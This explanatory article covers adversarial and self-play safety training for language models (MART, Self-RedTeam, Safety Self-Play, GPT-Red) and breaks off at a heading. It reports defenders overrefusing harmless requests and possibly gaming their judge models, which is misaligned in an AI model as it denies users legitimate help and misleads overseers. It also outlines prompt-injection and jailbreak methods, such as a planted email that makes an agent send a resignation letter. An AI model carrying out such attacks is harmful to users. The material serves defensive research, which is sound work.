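# Self-play and adversarial games in AI safety training, and the failures their attackers cannot reach

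## Attacker, defender and judge: how a safety-training game works

Adversarial safety training is a method for making an AI model safer by training it on inputs designed to make it fail. In its game form, one language model (the attacker) writes those inputs and another (the defender) responds. A judge, which can be a third model or an ordinary program, decides whether the attack worked. Both players then learn from the verdict, so the attacks keep changing as the defender improves.

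The idea comes from image recognition, where researchers in the 2010s trained classifiers on deliberately altered pictures. By 2022 DeepMind was using one language model to find failures in another, and in July 2026 OpenAI reported that it had trained its production model GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, a dedicated attacker model. Researchers disagree about how far the approach can go. Some argue that self-play, in which attacker and defender improve at the same time, leads towards a defender that no attack can break. Others think scale accounts for most of the improvement, or that the players need to be separate models with many opponents. One objection applies to all of these views. A defender learns from the attacks it meets, so a failure that its attacker never triggers may remain unchanged after training.

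### How a model learns from rewards

Developers first train a large language model on a huge quantity of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), which produces a model that continues documents. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model at this stage. Asked to complete a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it supplies the right name, then continues with fragments about executive orders, gambling law and the calendar. Turning such a model into an assistant that answers the question and stops takes further training, much of it reinforcement learning.

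In reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model a prompt, lets it write several answers, scores each one, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers a little more likely and low-scoring ones a little less. This doesn't require a correct answer for the model to copy. Suppose a model writes eight replies to someone who wants help stalking a neighbour, and six of them refuse. If refusals score well, the next eight replies will probably contain slightly more of them. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, describes the process as improving the model step by step without going far from the version that produced the answers. Staying close matters because the score is only a stand-in for what the developers want, as Lambert stresses, and a model trained too hard to maximise it can score well but behave badly.

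People can't score millions of answers by hand. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. If a task's result can be checked, a program can score it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes rewards based on matching an answer or running code. These methods are already a normal part of safety work. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), on the Chinese reasoning model of that name, describes a late reinforcement-learning stage for making the model more helpful and more harmless.

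During training, the judge can score only the answers that the attacker and defender write.

### What counts as a failure

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its rules forbid, for instance by presenting a request for malware as role-play. The person typing is the attacker. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. A user can do this in the chat window by overriding rules set by the company that runs the service. Indirect injection is more worrying, because the user is the victim and may never see the text that did the damage. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, explains that hackers hide the instructions in websites, documents or emails. The Decoder also lists calendar invitations, shared documents and forum posts. Almost anything an agent reads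 could hide an injection.

Researchers usually measure vulnerability by the attack success rate, but they compute it in different ways. In one experiment in *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) use it for the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeds. OpenAI's post on the same project, *GPT‑Red* (2026), averages over every attempt. The two methods can give very different results. If each attempt has a 5% chance of working and the attacker gets ten independent tries at each scenario, the average is 5%, but at least one attack succeeds in about 40% of the scenarios.

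A model can also achieve a low attack success rate by refusing every request, but then it is useless. Milder versions of this, in which a model turns down some harmless requests, are common and are called overrefusal. Any sensible training game has to penalize refusals of harmless requests.

### One round of the game

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes an automated attacker the company trained by reinforcement learning against its browser agent. In one demonstration, recounted in eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the agent later went through the inbox to write an out-of-office reply, it followed instructions hidden in the email and sent the user's CEO a resignation letter.

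That case makes a good training round. Following the seven steps that Wallace and colleagues give for their own system, it would go like this:

1. The training software picks a scenario: an inbox, a user who wants an out-of-office reply, and a defender model to write it.
2. It marks the one place where the attacker may write, here the body of an incoming email, and gives the attacker its goal, which is to get the resignation letter sent.
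3. The attacker writes the email. It can try drafts on the defender first and watch what happens. The software throws those trial runs away and only the final version counts.
4. An automatic check looks at whether the email respects the rules, such as the required format or a length limit. A rule-breaking attack earns zero.
5. The software places the email in the inbox, and the defender reads it and carries on with the task.
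6. The judge asks two questions. Did the letter go out? Did the user get the out-of-office reply?
7. Reinforcement learning updates both players. The attacker becomes more or less likely to write emails like this one, and the defender more or less likely to act as it did after reading it.

Suppose each prize is worth one point. If the letter goes out, the attacker gets the point and the defender gets nothing. If the letter stays unsent and the reply gets written, the defender gets the point. If the defender abandons the whole inbox at the first odd-looking message, nobody scores. So this isn't quite a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The second question is there to keep the defender doing its job.

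Judging is fairly easy here, since a program can check the sent folder. Jailbreaks leave no such record, so Wallace and colleagues score them with rubrics that measure how close an answer comes to the most harmful one possible, which leaves much more room for error.

### Four set-ups

In the simplest arrangement, developers train the defender on a fixed set of collected attacks, with no live attacker. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) came with a public set of 38,961 attacks, which gives an idea of how many attacks people could produce at the time. Wallace and colleagues argue that models quickly overfit to the attack patterns in such data and stay vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

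In the next arrangement the attacker learns while the defender stays frozen, with its parameters unchanged. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, set this up at DeepMind against a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. They first prompted a language model to write conversation-opening questions. Half a million questions drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time, or 18,444 failures. They then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, with the reward coming from a classifier that rated how offensive each reply was. The rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had found that asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible worked well. This narrowing is called mode collapse. Perez and colleagues could limit it with a penalty for straying from the attacker's starting behaviour,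 but this also reduced the number of successful attacks. I expect, on general grounds, that a frozen defender makes the problem worse, since a weakness that is never fixed keeps producing reward.

*MART*, a 2023 paper by Ge, Zhou and colleagues at Meta, trained an attacker and a defender in alternating rounds. Both started from the same 65-billion-parameter model, and about 1,700 hand-written prompts seeded the process. In each round, the attacker wrote prompts similar to those that had worked in the previous round. The defender answered them, and two reward models scored every answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness. Prompts that drew unsafe answers went into the attacker's next training set. Answers that scored well on both measures went into the defender's, so the defender learned by imitating its own best answers. A flat refusal to write a tweet stereotyping San Franciscans was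 left out because it scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness.

After four rounds, the defender's violation rate on separate test prompts had fallen from 31.4% to 4.8%, as measured by the safety model. Ge and colleagues stopped there because only about 10% of the attacker's new prompts still worked, too few to train on. They suspected that further progress would need outside attacks, from people or other methods. *MTSA* (2025) later applied the multi-round approach to longer conversations. OpenAI's work on Atlas follows a somewhat similar cycle. The company told ITPro that it keeps retraining its agents on the attacks where they currently fail.

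In simultaneous self-play, the rounds are so short that both players update on the same new exchanges. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has a single model play both attacker and defender, whereas GPT-Red trained against a group of separate defenders.

### The min-max objective

The mathematics behind all this is older than chatbots. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of adversarial training for image classifiers as a maximum nested inside a minimum. Split into two lines, it is

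$$W_{\theta}(x,y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\, W_{\theta}(x,y)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters, $x$ for a picture, $y$ for its correct label and $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution that the pictures come from. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the picture, chosen from a set $\mathcal{S}$ of permitted changes. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the classifier gets the label more wrong. In the first line, the attacker finds the permitted change that gives the highest loss on one picture, and $W$ is that worst-case loss. In the second line, the trainer chooses the parameters that make the average of $W$ over all pictures as small as possible.

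If the worst-case loss is small everywhere, no permitted attack can work. This guarantee covers only attacks in $\mathcal{S}$, which for Mądry and colleagues meant shifting each pixel by no more than a small amount. It also requires someone to find the worst case, or get close. They searched by repeatedly nudging the pixels in the direction that raised the loss, and for a handful of pictures they restarted the search from 100,000 random points. The results clustered tightly, which suggested that this kind of search would not find a much worse change. Their best network for handwritten digits kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried, and their network for small colour photographs kept 46%.

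A training game for language models uses the same structure, but the permitted change is a whole message, and a trained attacker searches for the most harmful one. Restarting that search from 100,000 points would not give anyone confidence that it had covered the English language, so in practice the inner maximum is the worst message the attacker happened to write.

### The attacker's range

The attacker's range is the set of inputs that an attacker produces often enough during training for the defender to learn from them. This range has no sharp boundary. If an attacker would write a certain kind of message once in ten million tries, and training runs for half a million tries, there is about a 5% chance that the defender sees even one. Such messages are effectively outside the range, even though the attacker could write them.

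The game can miss a failure because the attacker never or almost never writes the input that triggers it, because the rules exclude that input, or because the judge doesn't recognise the failure. A stronger attacker helps only with the first of these.

Perez and colleagues acknowledged that a language model inherits biases from its training text, so it writes about some topics and groups far more than others. Their main remedy was to generate a very large number of test cases. Rewarding attackers for success can make the coverage more uneven. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) reports that attackers tended to switch from topics with low success rates to easier ones. This helps them win, but it leaves the hard topics thinly tested, and the rare failures that remain there are the ones that most need a persistent attacker. Even GPT-Red is weak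 at attacks that take several turns of conversation, according to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*.

A game's rules can unintentionally exclude some failures. The DeepMind attacker received a reward of −3 whenever its text lacked a question mark, so it was penalized for such a message even if the reply was offensive. Wallace and colleagues let their attacker alter either a single tool response or a set of unprivileged files, which is realistic for many attackers but rules out an attack split between two tool responses. A game limited to single English messages would also exclude some failures. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025) found up to 195% more safety vulnerabilities in non-English conversations than in the standard test with single English messages.

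A judge's mistake can hide a failure that the attacker has already found. If the judge passes a harmful answer as safe, the defender is rewarded for it, while the attacker gets no reward for finding it and gradually shifts to other attacks. In the MART results, the trained defender's violation rate was 4.8% when scored by the safety model but 8.0% when scored by human raters. Before training, the safety model had given the higher rate, 31.4% against the humans' 17.2%.

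This looks like a defender that has learned to produce whatever its judge scores highly, though I doubt that is the full explanation. Ge and colleagues brought in human raters because they worried about this problem.

On the same prompts, the safety model also found fewer violations than people did in answers from two OpenAI models, neither of which had been trained to satisfy Meta's reward model. It found violations in 2.9% of ChatGPT's answers and 2.7% of GPT-4's, while people found them in 5.7% and 5.6%. On a second test set, from Anthropic, human raters counted fewer violations than the safety model did, at least for MART's defender. If the safety model had a blind spot for some prompts in the first set, that would explain these numbers about as well as the defender learning to exploit it. In either case, training could not correct the violations that the safety model missed.

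Judges also mistake harmless replies for harmful ones. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) lists an exchange in which a user asks how to tell whether their cat is a good friend, and the chatbot replies that cats are not capable of friendship with humans. The judge gave this reply a 0.99 probability of being toxic. An attacker rewarded for such mistakes will learn to prompt for harmless replies that the judge misclassifies.

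## The case for self-play: at equilibrium no attack succeeds

Liu and colleagues argue that training the attacker and the defender in turn leaves the defender permanently behind. They want both players to improve together until neither can do any better. They prove that, in an idealised version of the game, a defender that reaches this point answers every possible prompt safely. Their training system, Self-RedTeam, is meant to move the players towards this point.

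Self-play is appealing because patching known attacks has no natural end and nobody can list every jailbreak in advance. If the game leads to a safe end point, nobody needs such a list, because the attacker is rewarded for finding the jailbreaks that still work.

That end point is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own. In rock-paper-scissors, both players reach it by choosing at random, with each move equally likely. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) explains that John Nash proved every finite game has at least one equilibrium if the players may randomise. In a zero-sum game, the equilibrium also solves a min-max problem like the one Mądry and colleagues formulated for images.

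### Theorem 1 and its proof

In the idealised game, the attacker's strategy $\pi_A$ produces a prompt $y_A$, and the defender's strategy $\pi_D$ produces a reply $y_D$. A reward model gives the exchange a score $r(y_A, y_D)$ between −1 and 1. An unsafe reply scores exactly −1. A safe reply scores 0 or more, depending on how good it is. The defender wants a high score and the attacker a low one, so the game is zero-sum:

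$$\min_{\pi_A}\,\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}\left[r(y_A, y_D)\right]$$

Liu and colleagues also assume that a plain refusal always scores 0, since it is safe but unhelpful. Their Theorem 1 then states that if $(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium,

$$r(y_A, \pi_D^*(y_A)) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every prompt } y_A.$$

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the defender is at equilibrium but gives an unsafe reply to some prompt, $y^0$.

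1. An attacker could send $y^0$ every time. The average score would then be −1, the lowest possible.
2. At equilibrium, the attacker can't lower the score by switching strategy, so the score must already be −1.
3. Now replace the defender with one that refuses everything. It scores 0 whatever the attacker sends.
4. The defender has gained by switching, which is impossible at equilibrium. So there is no such prompt.

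The assumption about refusals means the defender always has a safe move. If refusing scored −1 on some prompts, perhaps because a user urgently needed an answer, step 3 would fail. But the assumption also allows equilibria in which the defender is useless. Suppose there is one prompt to which no reply beats a refusal. An attacker that always sends this prompt and a defender that refuses everything, even harmless requests such as cake recipes, are at equilibrium. This defender is safe, as Theorem 1 implies. To keep the defender useful, Liu and colleagues add harmless prompts and extra rewards to the game they actually train on.

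The proof still holds if the equilibrium is only approximate, which makes the case for self-play stronger than it first looks. Suppose training stops early, when each player could still gain by switching strategies, but always by less than half a point. If some prompt drew an unsafe reply every time, an attacker could bring the score down to −1 by sending it, so the current score would have to be below −0.5. A defender that refuses everything would then gain more than half a point, which contradicts the assumption, so no such prompt exists. The proof does require that no attacker, using any prompt at all, could gain half a point, and this is very hard to check.

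The proof has a gap because it treats the defender's reply to each prompt as fixed. Language models usually sample their replies, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. The proof then shows only that the *average* score on each prompt is at least 0. For example, if a good safe answer to some prompt scores 1 and an unsafe one scores −1, a defender that gives each half the time averages 0. An attacker already sending another prompt that scores 0 gains nothing by switching to this one, so a defender that fails on it half the time can still be at equilibrium.

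*MAGIC* (2026), a paper on a similar game, avoids this problem with a stricter condition called subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to give the best available reply to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If a safe reply is always available and scores higher than an unsafe one, it follows almost immediately that the defender's replies are all safe. But training scores the defender only on the prompts it receives, so the game doesn't enforce the stricter condition on prompts the attacker never sends.

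### Three prompts, two of them within reach

Step 1 of the proof requires an attacker that can send $y^0$. Suppose there are three harmful prompts, A, B and C, each best answered with a refusal, and the attacker can write only A and B.

| Prompt | Can the attacker write it? | Defender's reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Refusal | 0 |
| B | Yes | Refusal | 0 |
| C | No | Harmful answer | −1 |

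The attacker gets 0 from A, B and any mixture of them, so it can't gain by switching. The defender scores 0 on everything it receives, which is the most these prompts allow. Changing its reply to C wouldn't affect its score, because it never receives C. Both players are therefore at equilibrium, even though the defender would fail on C every time.

A defender that refuses all three prompts is also at equilibrium, but the game rewards it no more than the first defender. If the attacker learns to write C, the first defender is no longer at equilibrium, because the attacker will send C until the defender learns to refuse it.

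In a real model, learning to refuse A and B may well change the reply to C, since the same parameters produce all three replies. The defender will probably refuse C if it is a reworded version of A, but may not if C works quite differently. Only experiments can show how far the refusals generalise.

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues limit their theorem in a similar way, describing the practical game as one with restricted players. Attackers must follow a set format and remain able to produce harmless prompts, while defenders must also follow a format and must not refuse harmless requests. They write that at an equilibrium of this game, the defender is safe against any permitted attacker. They add that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium.

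They add that the theorem applies unchanged to the restricted game, but the proof does not seem to carry over directly. It uses an attacker that sends the same harmful prompt every round and a defender that refuses everything, and the restrictions appear to forbid both. The proof can probably be repaired by considering only the rounds meant to be harmful and using a replacement defender that refuses harmful prompts but still answers harmless ones. Even then, it would cover only the prompts that a permitted attacker may send.

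Self-play may also fail to converge. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games of perfect information, such as chess and Go. In other games, the players can cycle through strategies and end up with ones that are easy to exploit. Self-RedTeam is one of these other games, because the defender can't see what the attacker was asked to do and some rewards go to one player without reducing the other's.

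### How Self-RedTeam trains one model in two roles

Liu and colleagues give their model different instructions for each role. They chose a single model partly to save memory and partly so that it would find and correct its own blind spots.

Training starts from 26,000 seed prompts from WildJailbreak, a public synthetic dataset. Half describe something harmful, such as writing a program that deletes government files. The other half sound similar but are harmless, such as writing a program that reads public government files. Half of each kind goes straight to the defender. The attacker rewrites the rest, turning harmful seeds into stealthier versions of the same requests and harmless seeds into prompts that look suspicious but are still harmless.

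Each player reasons before it writes, and neither its opponent nor the judge sees this reasoning. The attacker can plan a disguise without revealing it, and the defender can work out what a request is really for. The judge is WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters that labels whether the prompt in each exchange is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.

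The main reward has two parts. The defender gains points for a harmless reply and loses the same number for a harmful one. It also gains points for refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, and loses points for the opposite. With illustrative weights of two points for the first part and one for the second, the defender's scores are as follows.

| | Refusal | Harmless reply that doesn't refuse | Harmful reply |
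|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | +3 | +1 | −3 |
| Harmless prompt | +1 | +3 | −1 |

The attacker's score is the defender's with the opposite sign. The attacker can therefore raise its score on a harmless prompt by getting the defender to refuse, so training discourages overrefusal as well as harmful replies. With these weights, every harmless reply scores above zero and every harmful one below, as the theorem requires. If the two parts had equal weight, a harmful reply to a harmless prompt would score 0, no worse than a refusal.

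Two smaller rewards are separate from this exchange. Both players gain points for following the required format for reasoning and answer, and lose points for breaking it. The attacker also earns a faithfulness reward if WildGuard gives the rewritten prompt the same label, harmful or harmless, as its seed, and is penalized if the label changes.

Before each update, the algorithm works out how much better or worse each output did than expected. It then rescales these values separately for the attacker and the defender, so that attacks are compared only with other attacks. Liu and colleagues found this step particularly important. Suppose that late in training the defender usually scores +3 and the attacker −3. An attack that scores −1 is then unusually good, but if the two roles' scores were pooled, it would look below average and training would discourage it.

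A run stops after 200 steps and takes about two to four hours on four high-end graphics processors. A penalty for moving away from the starting model limits the changes, but reinforcement learning alone still made some models worse at conversation. The open Chinese model Qwen2.5-14B's win rate fell from 36.9% to 21.0% on AlpacaEval 2, an automated comparison with answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The final version of Self-RedTeam therefore also trains on 30,000 ordinary requests with the starting model's own replies, which raised the win rate to 38.1%.

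### What the attacker can and can't write

The seeds largely determine the topics of the attacker's prompts. The attacker receives about 6,500 harmful seeds to rewrite, and if none of them involves a certain kind of harm, it has little incentive to produce prompts about that harm. This limit is fairly loose, because the faithfulness reward depends only on whether a prompt is harmful. The attacker is instructed to stay on topic, but no reward enforces this.

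The faithfulness reward itself imposes a tighter limit. If the attacker hides a harmful request so well that WildGuard labels it harmless, the attacker is penalised. The refusal reward also flips, so the defender gains points for complying. WildGuard may still label the reply harmful and deduct more points than the defender gained. But if the harm is also hard to detect in the reply, for instance because the reply supplies one innocent-looking piece of a larger plan, training rewards the defender for helping with a harmful request.

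Liu and colleagues had a good reason to include this term. Without it, the attacker could turn harmless seeds into harmful prompts, and the defender would lose the harmless examples that teach it when not to refuse. But the term also penalises some of the best-disguised requests, which real attackers have good reason to use.

Each round is also just one prompt and one reply, so the attacker can't build up to a request over several messages. An attacker that shares its parameters with a defender may also pick up the defender's tendency to refuse, which is one of several objections to having a single model play both roles. Across three checkpoints of Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's open model, the attacker refused 25% of the rewriting tasks, compared with about 0.1% or less for the Qwen attackers.

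### Does a moving opponent help?

Liu and colleagues tested the method on five models: Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B, and a copy of that Llama model with its safety behaviour removed. For comparison, they trained a defender alone on a fixed set of prompts. The table gives the attack success rate on WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts, which they kept out of training. Training for both the self-play and defender-only versions included the 30,000 ordinary requests.

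| Model | Before training | Defender only | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% | 65.5% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 56.6% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 25.9% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety removed | 99.1% | 43.2% | 24.0% |

Self-play does best in every row, and the improvement over the original models is large. However, these test prompts come from the same dataset as the seeds, and the advantage mostly disappears on prompts from other sources. On a set of jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt an unrestricted persona, self-play did very slightly worse than defender-only training for four of the five models. For Qwen2.5-14B, the rates were 10.6% with self-play and 10.4% with defender-only training. On ready-made attacks from HarmBench, a standard test collection, self-play did better for three models and slightly worse for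 two.

Self-play has a clearer lead when training leaves out the ordinary requests. Qwen2.5-14B then fails on 4.0% of the persona jailbreaks, against 12.2% for defender-only training, but this version is bad at conversation. So self-play seems to help beyond its home dataset, though much of that benefit is lost in making the model pleasant to use again.

The comparison also appears to have given the two defenders different kinds of prompts. As Liu and colleagues describe their data, the defender-only model seems to have trained only on the plain seeds. The self-play defender saw both plain and disguised seeds, and its training included 50% more samples. Some of its advantage on disguised prompts may come from having seen disguised prompts in training. To isolate the value of an opponent that adapts during training, one would have the original model rewrite the seeds once beforehand and train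 the defender on that fixed set.

The evidence on the attacker's side is more convincing. Liu and colleagues took about 250 attacks from near the end of a self-play run and about the same number from an attacker trained alone against a frozen defender. GPT-4o sorted each attack by its main strategy, using a published list of 35. The lone attacker used one strategy, wrapping the request in a detailed story, for 86.3% of its attacks. In self-play, no strategy accounted for more than 29.8%.

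They summarise this as an effective number of strategies, $2^H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the distribution in bits. An attacker that used five strategies equally often would have an effective number of five. The self-play attacker reached 4.6 and the lone attacker 1.9. This fits the theory well, because the attacker has to find a new trick when the defender learns to resist an old one.

Still, five of the 35 strategies made up about 99% of the self-play attacks. Training also made the attacks only slightly more varied. On a measure of how much they differ in meaning, the stripped Llama model scored 0.832 before self-play and 0.866 after it, so the moving defender mainly prevented a collapse in variety.

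More variety didn't reliably produce a safer defender either. Liu and colleagues found that self-play without private reasoning gave the least varied attacks, yet the resulting Llama 3.1 8B defender failed on only 2.4% of WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts. It did this partly by refusing too much, answering only 52.8% of harmless prompts that looked suspicious, compared with 98.4% for the original model. The final version, with private reasoning and the ordinary requests, answered 93.6%. It also refused far fewer harmless questions than a model trained with latent adversarial training, which disturbs internal activations.

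### Attacks that adapt

The tests so far use prompts that someone wrote in advance. Liu and colleagues also ran three automated methods that adapt to the target model. In PAIR, a language model repeatedly revises its prompt based on the target's replies. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm that keeps and recombines the prompts that work best. X-Teaming spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation so that each question looks innocent. GPT-4o planned these conversations, and a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters carried them out over three turns.

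| Model | PAIR | AutoDAN | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% | 88% → 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% | 88% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% | 76% → 66% |

Self-play roughly halved the success rate of PAIR on two of the models. X-Teaming still succeeded in 62% to 80% of cases, and because it was tested on only 50 harmful behaviours, the drop from 88% to 80% is a difference of four behaviours. These results fit the limited range of the training attacker, but range can't be the whole explanation. PAIR sends rewritten single prompts, much like the ones in training, while X-Teaming uses conversations that the training attacker could never hold. However, AutoDAN also sends single prompts, and on the smallest model its success rate fell less than X-Teaming's.

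These results can't show whether self-play beats defender-only training against adaptive attacks, because Liu and colleagues report only the original and self-play models. The results are certainly far from the equilibrium in the theorem. During training, the defender's rate of harmless replies levelled off near 100%, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the game is approaching a safe equilibrium. It could equally mean that the attacker has stopped finding new attacks, as MART's attacker nearly did after four rounds. Attacks from outside the game succeeded 66% of the time, which makes the second explanation more plausible.

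A defender could also have learned to score well with WildGuard without becoming safer, but Liu and colleagues offer evidence against this. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and scored it with WildGuard, it did better than the WildGuard-trained version on 8 of 11 measures. They also judged the adaptive attacks without WildGuard, using GPT-4o for X-Teaming and a HarmBench classifier for the rest.

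These checks make it unlikely that the gains are an artefact of one judge. The labels supplied with several test sets are weaker evidence, because they only show whether a *prompt* is harmful, and something still has to judge whether the reply was a refusal. None of the checks would reveal a kind of harm that all the judges miss.

### Safety Self-Play

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system called Safety Self-Play, in which one model again plays both attacker and defender. It starts from 5,000 harmful goals. A judge scores each reply from 1 (a refusal or safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance). The attacker receives (score − 1)/4 and the defender (5 − score)/4, so the two rewards always sum to 1.

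The main addition is a memory of past failures. If the attacker earns less than 0.5, the system stores the goal it was working on. If the defender earns less than 0.5, the system stores the prompt that beat it. It then replays stored cases in order of priority:

$$\text{priority}_i = (1-\bar r_i) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i+1}}$$

Here $\bar r_i$ is the latest reward on case $i$, $n_i$ is the number of times the system has replayed it, $N$ is the number of stored cases and $c$ is a constant. The first term favours cases whose reward is still low, and the second favours cases the system has rarely replayed. The system deletes a case once its reward reaches the threshold.

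Without this memory, the two players' rewards swung around 0.5 with no upward trend. Wang and colleagues attribute this to each player forgetting what it had learned against earlier versions of its opponent as it adapted to the current one. The pattern looks like the circling that can occur when self-play fails to converge. With the memory, both players' rewards tended to rise. Each pair of rewards adds up to 1, so the players can't both have been winning more of the same exchanges, and the rise must reflect progress on different sets of cases.

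In the reported results, none of six attack methods succeeded more than 3.5% of the time on either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3 8B. Removing the memory raised the success rates on Qwen2.5-7B from 1.3–3.0% to 4.3–5.8%. Splitting the roles between two models raised them to 4.9–7.1%, which somewhat supports the single-model design.

The final PAIR success rates, 2.4% for Safety Self-Play and 18.5% for Self-RedTeam, aren't comparable, so they don't show that Safety Self-Play is much better. Both teams also ran PAIR against the original Qwen2.5-7B. Wang and colleagues report that it succeeded 80.4% of the time, while Liu and colleagues report 30.5% for the same model and nominally the same attack.

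Safety Self-Play also has no harmless prompts in its game, so a defender that refused everything would earn a perfect score. Its models refused about 25% of the safe requests in OR-Bench, a test of overrefusal. Four rival defences refused more, but Wang and colleagues don't give the rate for the original models, so it's unclear how the training changed that rate. They acknowledge that the variety of attacks depends on the initial goals and on how inventive the base model is. Replaying old failures can't widen that range, because an attack enters the memory only after the attacker has written it.

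## The case for scale: GPT-Red and the training of GPT-5.6

A stronger attacker might find a wider range of attacks, which a memory of old failures can't achieve. Wallace and colleagues argue that an attacker finds more when developers jointly increase the amount it searches before committing to an attack, the variety of its training scenarios, and the computing power used to train it. GPT-Red is OpenAI's attempt to increase all three. The team started from GPT-5.5, the company's best model at the time, and used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a production GPT-5 model. They call it the largest documented safety training run. Self-RedTeam's runs, by comparison, took a few hours on four processors.

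Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved", and Nolan reported in December 2025 that OpenAI thought some attacks on AI browsers would probably persist. Wallace and colleagues hope for what they call a flywheel, in which each more robust GPT model gives the next attacker harder practice, and each stronger attacker produces better training data for the next GPT model.

### Searching before attacking

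GPT-Red can test and revise its attacks. It works in a terminal, where it saves a draft as a file, and a tool places the draft in the scenario and runs the defender on it. According to Wallace and colleagues, the tool returns a record of what the defender did, feedback from judge models and often the probability that the defender assigned to each token. Those probabilities can show that a failed draft came close to working, which a pass-or-fail verdict would not. GPT-Red edits the file and tries again until it accepts a draft or runs out of time. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's earlier attacker for the Atlas browser could similarly send injections to a simulator, which predicted how the browser agent would behave.

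GPT-Red can write code, so it can also automate its search for attacks. In one session that Wallace and colleagues reproduce, the defender had to name the first car brand in a message, and GPT-Red had to make it answer incorrectly. GPT-Red wrote a script that tried five wordings of one trick five times each. Four wordings worked every time and the fifth worked once, so GPT-Red submitted one of the four. In another session, it worked out a secret PIN by repeatedly dividing the remaining possibilities into groups and testing which group contained the PIN.

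One experiment measured how much this kind of search helps by giving a frozen attacker a fixed number of queries to the defender. The attacker either made all its attempts independently or made them in sequence, seeing the result of each before making the next. The tasks came from IH-Challenge, a dataset in which the attacker tries to make the defender break an instruction from the system or the developer. With the same number of queries, sequential attempts broke the defender on more tasks, and the advantage was clearest when the number of queries was large. The attacker had not been trained to attack, so the gain came from seeing earlier results.

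Training helps too. GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 when Wallace and colleagues gave both models the same number of queries. It also tended to use more queries when the number was not fixed.

### Turning ordinary work into attack scenarios

Self-RedTeam's attacker rewrote a fixed list of seed prompts. Most of GPT-Red's scenarios come from tasks that OpenAI already uses to train its models for ordinary work, such as browsing the web or fixing code.

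Suppose one of these tasks asks an agent to make slides from a downloaded market report. The training software pauses the agent just before it reads the report and gives GPT-Red the user's latest message, the original report and a goal, such as getting the agent to send simulated private data to an outside server. GPT-Red tests drafts with its tool and submits an altered report. The agent then resumes from where it stopped.

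The rest of the round follows the seven steps of the out-of-office example, except that in the first step the software also draws a defender from a population of models, so GPT-Red doesn't face the same opponent every time.

The conversion lets OpenAI keep the scenarios up to date with little extra work. When the company builds tasks to teach its models a new skill, it can also turn them into attack scenarios. Wallace and colleagues did this for web searches, email and calendar services, coding projects and the general-purpose functions that outside developers connect to GPT models. They also built scenarios in which the attack has to be an image. In these, GPT-Red uses an image generator, and any picture that replaces an existing one must preserve the facts that the user's task depends on. One of its attacks was a realistic coffee-shop receipt with a fraudulent web address printed on it.

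In a direct injection, the attacker writes in the chat itself, and a program can often judge whether the attack succeeded. It might check whether the defender revealed a PIN or failed to follow a required format. Direct injections also make controlled experiments easier, which is probably why most published experiments use them.

### Keeping the attacker honest

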